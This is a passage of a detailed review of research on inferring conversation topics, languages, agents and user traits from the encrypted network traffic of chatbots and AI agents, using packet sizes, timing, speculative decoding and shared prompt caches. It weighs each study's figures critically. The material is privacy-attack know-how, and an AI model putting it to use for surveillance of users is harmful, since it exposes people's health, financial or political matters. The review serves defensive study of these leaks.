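This is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true precision is probably higher for at least some models. Eight produced no false alarms even at the looser cut-off needed for 50% recall, so they probably had some margin at 20% recall. It is also unclear from the paper whether the projection combines the five trials. With no false alarms in any of the 11,716 background conversations, the limit would be 2.6 per 10,000 and the precision at least 7%. The researchers also introduced a small bias in the other direction by choosing the best classifier for each model using the same test results they reported.

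Demonstrating high precision directly would take a far larger test. At 20% recall and with one target conversation in 10,000, an observer would need to test about 150,000 background conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident that at least half the flagged conversations were on the target topic. Showing 90% precision with the same confidence would take about 1.35 million.

The recall figures are also less certain than they look, because the 2,000 target conversations in each test came from only 20 phrasings. A recall of 20% could mean that the classifier caught a fifth of the answers to every phrasing, or nearly all the answers to four phrasings and none to the rest. In the second case, a user's choice of words would determine whether the classifier detected the conversation. Bar Or remembered from his own trials that some ways of asking about money laundering got a lower probability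 than others.

Even at the pessimistic limit, the classifier could be useful as a first filter, because a flagged conversation would be about 150 times as likely to concern money laundering as one picked at random.

### More data, longer conversations and repeated observation

McDonald and Bar Or caution that the precision figures extrapolate from their test set and that "conservative interpretation is warranted". Microsoft's announcement adds that the volume and variety of the data limit the projections. The paper and the announcement both argue that a real observer could outperform the experiment by using more training data, conversations of several turns, and repeated observation of the same person. The paper calls its results a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

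The researchers have direct evidence only for the first of these. For GPT-4o on Azure, one of the less exposed models, they collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations, with 9.4 background conversations for each target. All three classifiers improved with more of this training data, and BERT did best, so the main results probably understate what was possible against some models. But the researchers reported the improvement in AUPRC, not as a false-alarm rate at a strict cut-off, so it doesn't show how precise the classifier would be for rare topics. The larger set had around 109,000 background conversations and could have given a much tighter estimate of that precision.

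The study used single questions with single answers, so it offers no evidence on whether longer conversations make a subject easier or harder to detect. They might help an observer by providing more traffic on the same subject, but might hinder detection if the user moves between topics or pastes in long documents.

A rough calculation shows that requiring a second alarm can make an observer's flags much more reliable. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about money laundering in both of two conversations, and everybody else in neither. Suppose also that the classifier has the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 0.13% and a recall of 20%. If the observer flags users only when both conversations trigger the classifier, it will find 4% of the users who asked about money laundering, and about 71% of its flags will be correct, compared with 1.5% when it flags single conversations. This assumes that false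 alarms are independent. But someone who often asks about banking rules might set off the same false alarm every time, and then a second alarm would add little evidence.

Other differences between the experiment and real surveillance would work against the observer. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the variety of real traffic and network noise could reduce performance. Their traffic came from cloud machines sending short questions to developer APIs. A phone with a poor connection would produce messier timing, though the sizes might be less affected. "Lower bound" is too strong a description of the result because the experiment leaves out factors that could push it in either direction.

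### From one question to a topic

The classifiers recognized held-out phrasings of a question they had been trained on, but many of the hundred versions are nearly identical. "Is money laundering illegal?" appears with and without "Hey," in front of it, and several others ask whether the "system", "scheme" or "method" of money laundering is illegal. Some ask about the history of the prohibition or the differences between countries, but all concern the law. An accountant worried about an employer's transfers, or a journalist asking for help with an article on shell companies, would get quite different answers, and the study doesn't show whether the classifier would flag those conversations.

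The choice of background conversations matters as much. False alarms are most likely in conversations that resemble the target, such as one about whether tax evasion or insider trading is a crime. A random sample of Quora questions would contain few of these. The researchers did not test similar conversations separately, so it is unclear how much the classifier was detecting money laundering and how much it was detecting the typical answer to a short question about whether something is legal. An observer looking for conversations about a banned political movement would likewise have to distinguish them from ordinary questions about politics.

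*SkillWatermark* (2026), which proposes a different way of extracting information from agent traffic, makes a related criticism. It argues that because users can write anything, the success of classifiers like McDonald and Bar Or's depends directly on whether the prompt appears in the training data. This is literally wrong, since the test phrasings were not in the training data, but a weaker version is persuasive because the classifier had seen 80 close variants of every test question. Weiss and colleagues' attack lost about half its success on unfamiliar subjects, and a topic classifier might do worse on them too.

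Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. One would no longer be possible for some of the services, because OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft changed their traffic after hearing of the results and before publication. All the scores come from traffic captured before those changes, with models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they describe how exposed the services were at that time.

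In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues reported in October 2025 that they had recovered conversation topics from streamed traffic with high precision. This supports the finding that different topics produce different traffic patterns.

In September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues tried broader categories. They wrote ten prompts for each of six kinds of request: summarising, coding, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent each prompt 100 times to each of ten open models running on their own server. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 of the 60 prompts and tested it on the other 12. On average, the classifiers identified the right category from the answers alone 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The abstract gives a higher average for the task, 76.7%.

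They also tested a classifier given only the size and timing of the requests, because requests for a summary contain the text to be summarised and their greater length could give them away. It was right 51.7% of the time. The 67.4% result excludes the request packets. Coding and mathematics were the hardest pair to separate, since both tend to produce answers in several structured steps. Timing alone did better than packet size alone, at 55.4% against 49.1%, unlike in most of the services McDonald and Bar Or tested. This may be because traffic from the researchers' own server had cleaner timing than traffic from a busy commercial service, but they did not test this explanation.

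These categories are kinds of task rather than subjects, and Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier had only a handful of example prompts for each, so its lower scores do not contradict McDonald and Bar Or's. They do suggest that recognising a varied category from unseen prompts is much harder than recognising a new wording of one question. The errors would also matter more in a search for something rare. Summaries were the easiest category, with a recall of 79.9% and a precision of 75.7% when each category made up a sixth of the traffic, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If only one request in 10,000 were for a summary and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 0.2% of the flagged requests would be for summaries. A stricter cut-off would raise that share and miss more summaries, but the classifier simply picked the most likely of the six categories.

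## Experiments on timing and speculative decoding

The gaps between messages can help reveal a topic because modern services don't use the same amount of computation for every token. McDonald and Bar Or could measure this effect on commercial services but couldn't observe the servers that caused it. Four earlier studies examined how the way a server produces tokens affects its traffic, partly on machines the researchers ran themselves.

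### Why some text comes faster

A plain language model runs all its calculations once per token, so an easy word takes about as long as a hard one. Some speed-ups, such as storing the model's numbers at lower precision, make every answer faster by roughly the same factor. Carlini and Nasr list eight newer techniques that save work only where the text is easy to predict. They point out that it is easier to predict what follows "1 + 2 =" than what follows "log(53.5) =". These techniques make answers faster on average, but they also make the speed of each answer depend on its content.

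The best known of these techniques is speculative decoding, in which a process that uses little compute proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single run. This saves time because the large model would need one run per token to generate them. The large model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, discards the rest, and generates the next token itself. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, cite speed-ups of two to five times and name Google and Cerebras among the companies that use the technique.

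In a version of the rash conversation with a longer answer, the chatbot has written "See a doctor if". A process that guesses four tokens at a time proposes " the", " rash", " gets" and " worse". The large model accepts all four and generates the next token, a full stop, in the same run, so five tokens are ready at once.

Later, the chatbot has written "This looks most like", and the guesses are " an", " allergic", " reaction" and a full stop. The large model instead picks the first token of "pityriasis rosea", a less common skin condition. It rejects " an" and discards the other three guesses because they followed from it, so this run yields only one token.

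| Text so far | Guesses accepted | Tokens ready together |
|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor if" | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| "This looks most like" | 0 of 4 | 1 |

In this version of the technique,

tokens from one run = accepted guesses + 1

and a whole answer produces a sequence of such numbers, for instance 5, 1, 1, 3, 5. Stock phrases push the numbers up and unusual names push them down, so different answers tend to leave different sequences.

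The sequence reaches the network in one of two forms. If the server puts all the tokens from a run into one packet, an observer sees packets of different sizes. If it sends each token separately, the observer sees bursts with pauses between them. In their work on NetEcho, Zhang and colleagues saw both forms at DeepSeek, whose API sent packets at steady intervals in a few distinct sizes and whose chatbot sent bursts. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore classes the leak as traffic analysis in which timing may play a part, rather than as a pure timing leak.

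### Two prompts, two topics and ten languages

Carlini and Nasr tested five of the eight techniques on their own server, with an encrypted connection to a simulated user. The observer kept only packet arrival times. In the simplest test, the user asked for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order, and a classifier told the two requests apart almost every time. Carlini and Nasr limited each answer to 150 tokens so that length could not reveal which request the user had made.

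They then simulated conversations of up to eight rounds, with ChatGPT playing a user who wanted either medical advice or help with programming. A classifier trained on other conversations identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the technique, compared with 50% for guessing. The abstract summarises this as "90%+ precision".

The attack's success rate rose considerably as the conversations went on, although the simulated users made the task easier by never changing the subject. The two topics also produce very different text. Program code repeats names and symbols that are probably easy to guess, so the result is only weak evidence that the attack could tell one illness from another.

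Carlini and Nasr first checked whether the speed of commercial services depended on content. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo answered the easy requests 10% faster than the harder ones, and the April 2024 release answered them twice as fast. OpenAI had evidently adopted some technique of this kind, though the experiment could not show which one.

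They went on to test what an observer could infer from the traffic of these services.

| Service | What the classifier had to identify | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, API | which of two prompts | 50% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | which of two prompts | 50% | 60%, later 100% |
| ChatGPT website | medical or programming question | 50% | 79% (GPT-4), 82% (GPT-4o) |
| ChatGPT website | which of ten languages | 10% | 49% (GPT-4), 48% (GPT-4o) |

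The first attempt on Claude did poorly because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which obscured the timing of individual tokens. Carlini and Nasr raised the result to 100% by using packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet contained.

The website tests used sizes as well as timing, and German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognise. Languages differ in both the length and the predictability of their tokens, so it is unclear how much timing contributed to this result. In the topic test, the researchers asked 40 questions 20 times each. They do not mention training and testing on different questions, as McDonald and Bar Or later did, so the classifier may partly have recognised particular questions rather than topics.

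A classifier with about 80% accuracy would also produce mostly false alarms for a rare topic. If one conversation in a hundred were medical, and the classifier had the same error rate on medical and other conversations, only about 4% of the conversations it flagged would be medical.

These classifiers could also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day's traffic and tested them repeatedly over a month. Success stayed high against two Claude models and declined gradually against GPT-4 Turbo. It fell to the level of guessing against GPT-3.5 after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An observer would have to keep collecting new examples and wouldn't be told when the old ones had stopped working.

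### Recognising a question from a known list

Wei and colleagues studied a narrower case, suited to a medical chatbot that handles a limited set of queries. They took 50 questions about diseases from a public dataset and recorded the traffic pattern of each one up to 30 times. They then tested whether a classifier could identify which of the 50 a user had asked, using five new recordings of each question. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

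The experiments covered four forms of speculative decoding, which differ in where the guessed tokens come from. The models' temperature greatly affected three of them.

| Technique | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | a stored collection of text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | word sequences saved during earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
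| EAGLE | the large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Wei and colleagues tested each technique with a different language model, so the percentages are not a fair comparison of the techniques. They ran the first three locally and EAGLE on a remote server with vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* attributes an accuracy of over 90% to vLLM deployments, but the best result with vLLM was 77.6%. The higher figures came from the local prototypes.

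At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the classifier mostly has to recognise a text it was trained on. For LADE, two recordings of the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for different questions. More randomness changes the wording, which changes the sequence of accepted guesses. REST was the exception, with a more stable pattern, because its guesses come from a fixed collection of earlier conversations.

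This result is compatible with McDonald and Bar Or's finding that temperature had no significant effect on GPT-4o. Their classifier had to detect a topic and was trained on thousands of varied answers to a hundred wordings. Recognising one exact question depends much more on the model giving similar answers each time.

Accuracy was similarly high on 50 questions that all began "What are the symptoms of", so the attack did not depend on differences in sentence form. Accuracy dropped sharply when the user's wording differed from the wording in training. On questions that ChatGPT had rephrased, the best accuracy was 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST.

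In a harder version, the researchers trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases listed by a language model, then tested it on the original questions. They counted a guess as correct if another language model judged the predicted disease's symptoms to be similar to those of the real one. Accuracy was 23 to 25% for LADE and BiLD and 35 to 36% for REST, compared with 6% for a random choice from the list. An observer would therefore learn something about an unfamiliar question, but would usually guess a disease with different symptoms.

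All of these tests were closed-world, which suits a symptom checker with a fixed menu. They did not measure how many unrelated conversations with a general chatbot would resemble one of the 50.

Carlini and Nasr, and separately Wei and colleagues, also tested active attacks, in which the attacker influences or sends the prompts instead of only watching the traffic. These attacks exposed more specific information than passive observation did.

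### Packet sizes hold up better than timing

Wei and colleagues compared packet sizes with arrival times in the vLLM test. The server was in a commercial data centre, and the user was on a university network more than 1,500 miles away. At a temperature of 0.3, they identified 77.6% of the questions from packet sizes and 14.4% from arrival times. With the kind of classifier that Carlini and Nasr had favoured, they identified 27.2% from sizes and 2.6% from arrival times, the latter barely better than guessing.

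A packet's size doesn't normally change on its way to the user, but its arrival time depends on every queue it passes through. A busy server adds more delay. When Wei and colleagues simulated a heavy load, the timing classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 6.4%.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of packet sizes. Wei and colleagues simulated load with a statistical model of delays, not real competing traffic. The size results are identical with and without this load at every temperature, which suggests that they reused the results instead of measuring again. Their size method also added up packets that arrived close together, so very irregular delays could disrupt it too.

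McDonald and Bar Or's results mostly agree, though timing did better when Pouryousef and colleagues tested it on their own server. Carlini and Nasr found with Claude that sizes and timing can be more useful together than apart, because the sizes let them match delays to tokens.

Packet sizes have this advantage only while they vary with the text. Hiding the length of each token does not remove that variation, because a packet with five tokens is still larger than a packet with one. In a test where every token had the same length, Wei and colleagues still identified more than half of the questions.

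### Secrecy as a guessing game

Cryptographers often define secrecy through a game, and Carlini and Nasr describe one for timing. A user flips a fair coin to decide whether to send a message with a certain property, such as being about medicine. The adversary sees only when the parts of the answer arrive and has to guess how the coin fell. If P is the probability of a correct guess, a common way to score the adversary is

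advantage = 2P − 1

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. The GPT-3.5 result of 94.7% corresponds to an advantage of about 0.89, and the first attempt on Claude to 0.2.

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal framework based on indistinguishability, the requirement that an adversary cannot do noticeably better than guessing. It then uses an attack to show that real streaming services fail to meet this requirement. The attack infers from the traffic how long the tokens are and whether the server produced them with a speed-up such as speculative decoding.

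A service can fail the indistinguishability standard without exposing anything a user would care about. For example, an observer can easily tell a one-word answer from a long essay on any streaming service that doesn't disguise the amount of text, even if the server uses no speed-up. The standard is most useful for judging defences, because a defence that meets it protects against future classifiers as well as current ones. Tests on actual private information are more informative about how much existing services reveal.

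Soleimani and colleagues ran such tests on medical and financial applications, predicting private attributes with 71 to 92% accuracy on a vLLM service and 50 to 90% on ChatGPT. How good these accuracies are depends on how many values each attribute can take. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for an attribute with two equally common values, but only 10% of the time for one with ten. The wide range on ChatGPT suggests that some attributes were much better hidden than others.

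### The missing pattern in GPT-4o's API

Later measurements of OpenAI's service gave different results. For NetEcho, Zhang and colleagues built two versions of their topic classifiers, which chose among ten medical or ten legal categories. One version used only the number of tokens that arrived together. The other also used the lengths of the tokens or of the groups they arrived in.

| Service | Counts only, medical | Counts only, legal | With lengths, medical | With lengths, legal |
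|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| vLLM with speculative decoding | 76.5% | 60.9% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

On DeepSeek and vLLM, token counts per packet revealed a great deal on their own. This supports Wei and colleagues' explanation of the leak, with different servers and questions from theirs. On GPT-4o's API, the counts did hardly better than guessing because about 98% of packets contained exactly two tokens, so the counts barely varied between conversations. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same query twice, DeepSeek's pattern was nearly the same both times, but GPT-4o occasionally sent bursts that did not recur.

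Zhang and colleagues note that this conflicts with the findings of Soleimani and colleagues. They suggest that OpenAI either used more speed-ups than before or deliberately rearranged its packets. The measurements fit both explanations. A server can also use speculative decoding and still send tokens in pairs, so the number of tokens per packet no longer matches the number of accepted guesses.

The conflict may be smaller than it appears. Soleimani and colleagues' attack also used token lengths, and when Zhang and colleagues added lengths to theirs, their accuracy on GPT-4o rose to between 73% and 81%, within the 50 to 90% range that Soleimani and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. The two groups also tested different applications at different times, and OpenAI could have changed its service between the tests. The safest reading is that the pattern of accepted guesses leaked from some services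 but not others, so a result for one provider cannot be assumed to hold for others.

### Answers that arrive all at once

An obvious defense against these leaks is to stop streaming and send each answer only when it is complete. An observer then cannot see individual tokens or runs, but can still see how long the user waited and how large the answer was. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) tested how much these two quantities reveal. They are not the group behind NetEcho, but two of them also worked on the study by Wei and colleagues.

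Their method relies on plain generation taking about the same time for every token, which makes the total time proportional to the number of tokens. On the open models they tested, the correlation between the two was at least 0.987, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

The number of tokens can reveal the language of a translation because text of the same size is split into more tokens in some languages than in others. Suppose a model needs 20 milliseconds per token and produces two translations of 600 bytes each. The French one has 150 tokens and takes 3 seconds, while the Korean one has 300 tokens and takes 6. An observer sees that the sizes are the same but the times differ. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie combined the ratio of tokens to bytes with the length of the translation relative to the original, which also varies by language.

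The experiments covered three translation models with 10 to 13 target languages. In the network test, the user's computer was in Ohio and the server in Oregon. The classifier identified the target language from 50 requests by the same user, with an average precision of 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% for the three models. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three. Related languages were harder to separate, and precision for Spanish ranged from 51.8% to 67.8%.

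With exact token counts for one of the models, accuracy rose from 48.0% with a single request to 82.5% with 50. The observer also had to know the source language, and the server handled only one request at a time. A busy translation service would probably produce less regular timings.

A second experiment looked at models that choose between two labels and then explain their choice. For example, an assistant that sorts pairs of arguments into "similar" and "not similar" may write longer explanations for one label than for the other. Given exact token counts, the classifier identified the label one open model chose in 63.1% to 66.7% of cases on average across 12 tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

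The success rate rose by about 15 percentage points when the researchers put examples in the prompt to exaggerate the difference in length. With these examples, they identified GPT-4o's label in 74.7% of cases over the internet, using only timing and input length. Because of these examples, the figure is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary applications.

On GPT-4o, the correlation between tokens and total time was only 0.370. The time per token could vary more than twofold, which the researchers attribute mainly to conditions on OpenAI's servers. They partly corrected for this by sending their own requests during the same period to estimate the current speed. Speculative decoding produces some tokens much faster than others, which adds a pattern to streamed answers but may also have weakened the correlation with total time.

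### Delays that another customer can measure

Shared caches can leak information through timing, even to someone with no access to the victim's network traffic. Many services store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the first token arrive sooner. If customers share this store, one of them can send a prompt and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent one with the same beginning. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such storage at 8 of 17 providers in September and October 2024, and sharing between unrelated customers at seven of them. OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that converts text into numbers for searching; its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after hearing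 from the researchers. Storage remains routine. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, gives a default lifetime of five minutes, and Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* states that other projects cannot use a customer's stored Claude prompts. The risk persists wherever an operator still shares the store between customers to save computing time. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) estimated in November that separating customers raised the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a mid-sized model under moderate load. *Mirage* and *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) both propose protections with less overhead.

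## Studies of agent traffic and model identification

A chatbot usually answers a question with one stream of text, but an agent may call its model many times for a single task. Between calls, it searches the web, runs code or waits for other services. Suppose the user with the rash asks an agent to find a dermatologist with a free appointment this week. The agent sends the request to its model, which returns a request for a web search. The agent runs the search, opens several clinics' websites, sends their text to the model and continues until the model has enough information to answer. Each step produces traffic, and similar tasks tend to involve similar steps in a similar order.

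How much of this an observer sees depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on a provider's servers, the user's network carries only the request and whatever the provider sends back, so a web search appears as a pause. If it runs on the user's own computer, the user's internet provider can also see the connections to the search service and the clinics.

| Traffic | Typical observer | What the observer can use |
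|---|---|---|
| Between a user and an agent on a provider's servers | the user's internet provider | pauses, and bursts of text, images or files |
| Between a local agent and websites | the user's internet provider or employer | names of the sites, their order and the amount of data |
| Between an agent and its model | a network between the two | number, size and timing of model calls |
| Between agents of different organisations | networks and hosting companies between them | which agents communicate, when and how much |

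### Recognising an agent and its user

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind NetEcho, studied traffic between users and agents on OpenAI's servers. They call their method AgentPrint. The agents were versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, files and tools, which people had shared on OpenAI's marketplace.

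Different activities produced visibly different traffic patterns. An image generator sent a short description, paused, then produced a large burst of data. A diagram tool sent text, called an outside service once, then sent nothing for a long time. Plain conversation produced a fairly even flow of data. These patterns span seconds and whole files, so hiding the length of individual tokens would leave much of them intact.

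The researchers chose 50 of the most popular agents, leaving out duplicates and any that used no tools. They asked each agent to describe its functions and write requests that would trigger them, then refined the results into 150 prompts per agent. A program submitted the prompts through a browser while the researchers recorded the traffic. After filtering, they had 7,311 traces from the 50 agents.

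They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a closed-world test, the average F1 over the 50 agents was 0.866 when the observer could use all the traffic from the user's browser, and 0.824 with only the traffic to and from ChatGPT. The browser also sent traffic to other websites because, when an answer contained a link, the program followed it half the time. A separate classifier recognised what an agent was doing, such as creating an image or analysing a document, with an F1 of 0.924 according to the main text and 0.889 according to the supplement.

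The researchers designed the prompts to trigger each agent's distinctive functions and discarded text-only answers of under 500 characters, which made identification easier than it would be in ordinary use. Giving identical prompts to agents with similar functions made it harder. The classifier did worst on agents that mostly answered in plain text, often confusing them with one another.

In an open-world test, F1 fell only slightly, to 0.848. But the test's 166 unfamiliar agents contributed only 428 traces, under 6% of the total. By October 2024, the marketplace's 755,297 custom chatbots had held more than 172 million conversations. The 50 monitored agents had accounted for about 48 million as of that August, so roughly 70% of real conversations were with agents outside the monitored set. False alarms from those conversations would lower F1 far more than they did in the test.

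Knowing which agent someone uses can be enough to reveal something private about them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had a language model assess 12,432 agents that each had more than 1,000 conversations. The model classified 3,184 of them as directly revealing the user's occupation, 110 the user's health and 25 the user's political orientation. An observer interested in health or politics could monitor only the few agents that reveal that information.

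The researchers also tried to infer each user's occupation from the agents that user used over time. They matched each agent's functions to the work activities listed in O\*NET, a US government database of 923 occupations, and ranked 12 broad categories of work for each user. The correct category was among the top three for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models could help with at least 40% of work activities. Across all occupations, the figure was 58.9%. Three categories picked at random would include the correct one 25% of the time.

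These percentages measure only the second half of the attack, predicting a job from a list of agents. A language model invented the simulated users' habits from job titles and descriptions, so the results partly reflect the associations it makes between jobs and agents. The researchers simulated errors in identifying agents by randomly swapping positions in each user's ranking. They also asked 49 real people which agents they preferred, and the correct job category was among the top three predictions for 69.1% of them. This is better evidence that agent use reflects occupation, but the small sample gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The researchers did not capture these people's traffic, so the study does not show the whole attack working on a real user.

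### Websites visited by a local research agent

Someone might run a research agent on their own computer so that no AI company sees the question. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an internet provider could still learn from the agent's browsing. GPT Researcher, the open-source agent in the main experiment, visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question, depending on the question set. A domain is the main part of a web address, such as a clinic's name followed by ".com".

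The observer in this study sees domain names as well as sizes and times. It reads the names from the computer's address look-ups or from the opening messages of connections, so the attack assumes that the user has encrypted neither and is not using a VPN or Tor. The abstract describes the visible data as IP addresses, but the experiments used domain names. IP addresses would probably be less informative, because many unrelated sites share a hosting company's addresses.

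The researchers gave GPT-4o five example domain lists, each paired with the question behind it, then asked it to infer the question behind a new list. The questions came from public collections for testing search engines, with 20 from each reserved for testing. GPT-4 then compared each reconstruction with the original on four scales from 0 to 1, which the researchers call OBELS. The researchers also tested traces with a smaller share of the domains. At 2%, a trace would contain only one or two domains, so those scores roughly show what the method achieves with very little information.

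| What GPT-4 compared | All domains | 2% of domains |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task, such as comparing or planning | 0.770 | 0.345 |
| Type of source, such as a health database | 0.735 | 0.410 |
| Specific subject | 0.520 | 0.275 |
| Level of detail | 0.640 | 0.315 |

The abstract summarises the first two scores as recovery of "over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. Jeong and colleagues designed the scales to reward a reconstruction that would send an agent to similar sites, even if the wording differs, so the figure is not the share of questions or facts recovered. They give the example of a request to compare the digital nomad visas of Italy and Spain, for which they would count "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful reconstruction, although it names neither country. Such a reconstruction would be less useful to an observer who cares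 about the countries than to one who only wants to know that the user may be planning to move.

The results also depended on the questions and the agent. On another collection of questions, the score for the specific subject was 0.430. Traces from two agents that browse less widely, AutoGen and Browser-Use, scored 0.400 and 0.390 on the same scale. Hiding part of GPT Researcher's browsing made little difference at first, because its visits often covered the same subjects. The subject score was still 0.515 with only 40% of its domains visible. Most of the information came from the names of the sites, and adding the times of visits brought no consistent improvement.

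In a second experiment, the researchers inferred personal traits from a week of browsing. They used 35 synthetic profiles, each with 32 traits, including age, religion, employment and political views. For each profile, GPT-4o wrote three to five prompts for each of seven sessions, working five chosen traits into them. AutoGen carried out the prompts, and another language model estimated all 32 traits from the domains. The researchers scored each estimate from 0 to 1 for closeness to the true value.

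For the most exposed profile, the attack recovered 19 of the 32 traits with a score above 0.7. It typically recovered 12 to 14 after seven sessions, compared with 6 to 10 after three. The highest average scores were 0.98 for health insurance, 0.90 for veteran status and 0.88 for employment status.

An observer could score high on some of these traits without seeing the traffic. About nine in ten people in the United States have health insurance, and fewer than one adult in ten is a veteran. If the profiles resemble that population, an observer who assumed everyone was insured and nobody was a veteran would score about 0.9 on both traits. Political views, which scored around 0.7, are harder to guess this way. Traits that GPT-4o had worked into the prompts also scored higher than the rest, and real users might mention their circumstances less often. The increase in scores from three sessions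 to seven is more convincing evidence that browsing itself revealed traits, because the same guesses would score equally well with either number of sessions.

### Which model is answering

A connection to a provider's servers usually reveals the company but not which of its models is answering. An observer might want to identify the model because a classifier trained on one model's traffic may fail on another's. In *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), Alhazbi and colleagues proposed identifying models by timing. According to the summary in Zhang and colleagues' NetEcho paper, different models had stable patterns in the gaps between tokens, and an outsider could tell them apart from timing alone.

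Pouryousef and colleagues tested model identification in September 2026 with the same 60,000 exchanges they used to classify prompts. The classifier had to identify which of the ten models had answered, again on prompts it had not seen in training. They repeated the test with different groups of measurements to see which information mattered. A burst here is a run of consecutive packets in the same direction, described by its size, duration and distance from the next burst.

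| Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% |
| Bursts only | 94.2% |
| Packet sizes only | 87.8% |
| Timing only | 66.5% |
| Total volume and direction only | 30.2% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The abstract gives a higher figure, 97.7%, as it also does for identifying the kind of prompt.

Identification from timing alone was therefore well above chance, which fits Alhazbi and colleagues' finding, but the way the server packaged the answer was much more revealing. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the size of the smallest burst barely varied within each model and took eight different values across the ten models. If it never varied within a model, an observer could name the right model 80% of the time from that size alone, by guessing one model for each value.

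They suggest that this constant may come from how the server streams or ends an answer, or from metadata it adds. For example, many streaming formats repeat the model's name in every message, so a longer name makes every message longer. If the cause is something like this, the classifier relied partly on a label that a change of format could remove. The results therefore do not establish that the way each model writes makes it this identifiable.

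The models' behaviour probably contributed too. Two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, one with extra training for scientific reasoning, were almost always distinguishable, with recall of 100% and 96.7%. Extra training can change the length and layout of a model's answers without changing its underlying design. Most errors were confusions between two models with different designs.

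All ten models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. A commercial provider may run several models with the same software and message format, which would remove some of the differences in their traffic. The provider's speed can also vary, as Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found with GPT-4o.

The test was also closed-world. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with 20. It also fell to about 70% when the researchers surrounded each prompt with extra instructions.

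### What a team of agents is working on

The same study included teams of two to five agents that divided a task among themselves. The tasks came from ten categories, such as bargaining, bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Every agent used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers could attribute differences in traffic to the task rather than the model. In some runs all the agents exchanged messages directly, and in others a central planner coordinated them. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents.

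The classifier identified the category of unseen tasks 85.3% of the time when agents communicated directly and 86.0% with a central planner, compared with 10% for guessing. In their abstract, Pouryousef and colleagues report "up to 90.7%" and 2,838 runs, but they give 3,970 runs when describing their methods. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the dataset, which would explain both differences, but they do not say so.

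Much of this accuracy came from the amount of text the agents sent. The most useful measurement in both arrangements was the size of bursts from the agents to the model. The task categories came from different existing benchmarks, and a contract clause or a software bug report may have a typical length whatever an agent does with it. The researchers removed request traffic for this reason when they classified single prompts. They kept it for the teams, but also ran a test without any size information, in which accuracy was 54.0% with direct communication and 58.7% with a planner. These figures are better evidence that the order and timing of the work reveal the task.

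With traffic from only one agent, the classifier was right 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly and 78.0% when they used a planner. Accuracy fell more when the way the agents coordinated changed between training and testing. It averaged 83.0% when the classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52.0% when it trained on one and tested on the other. An observer who does not know how a team is organised would therefore make many more mistakes, although still far fewer than by guessing.

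The researchers captured the agents' traffic inside a single computer, so its timing lacked the disturbance that a real network adds. They also assumed the observer knew when each run began and ended. Runs would be much harder to separate in an office with many agents working at once.

### Agents compared with ordinary software

Zhang, Deng and colleagues argue that agents create a new privacy risk because traffic from a text chatbot reveals little beyond the length and frequency of conversations. The experiments on text reconstruction and topic detection contradict the claim that chatbot traffic reveals so little. Agents may still reveal more than other software does, because their work has a recognisable structure.

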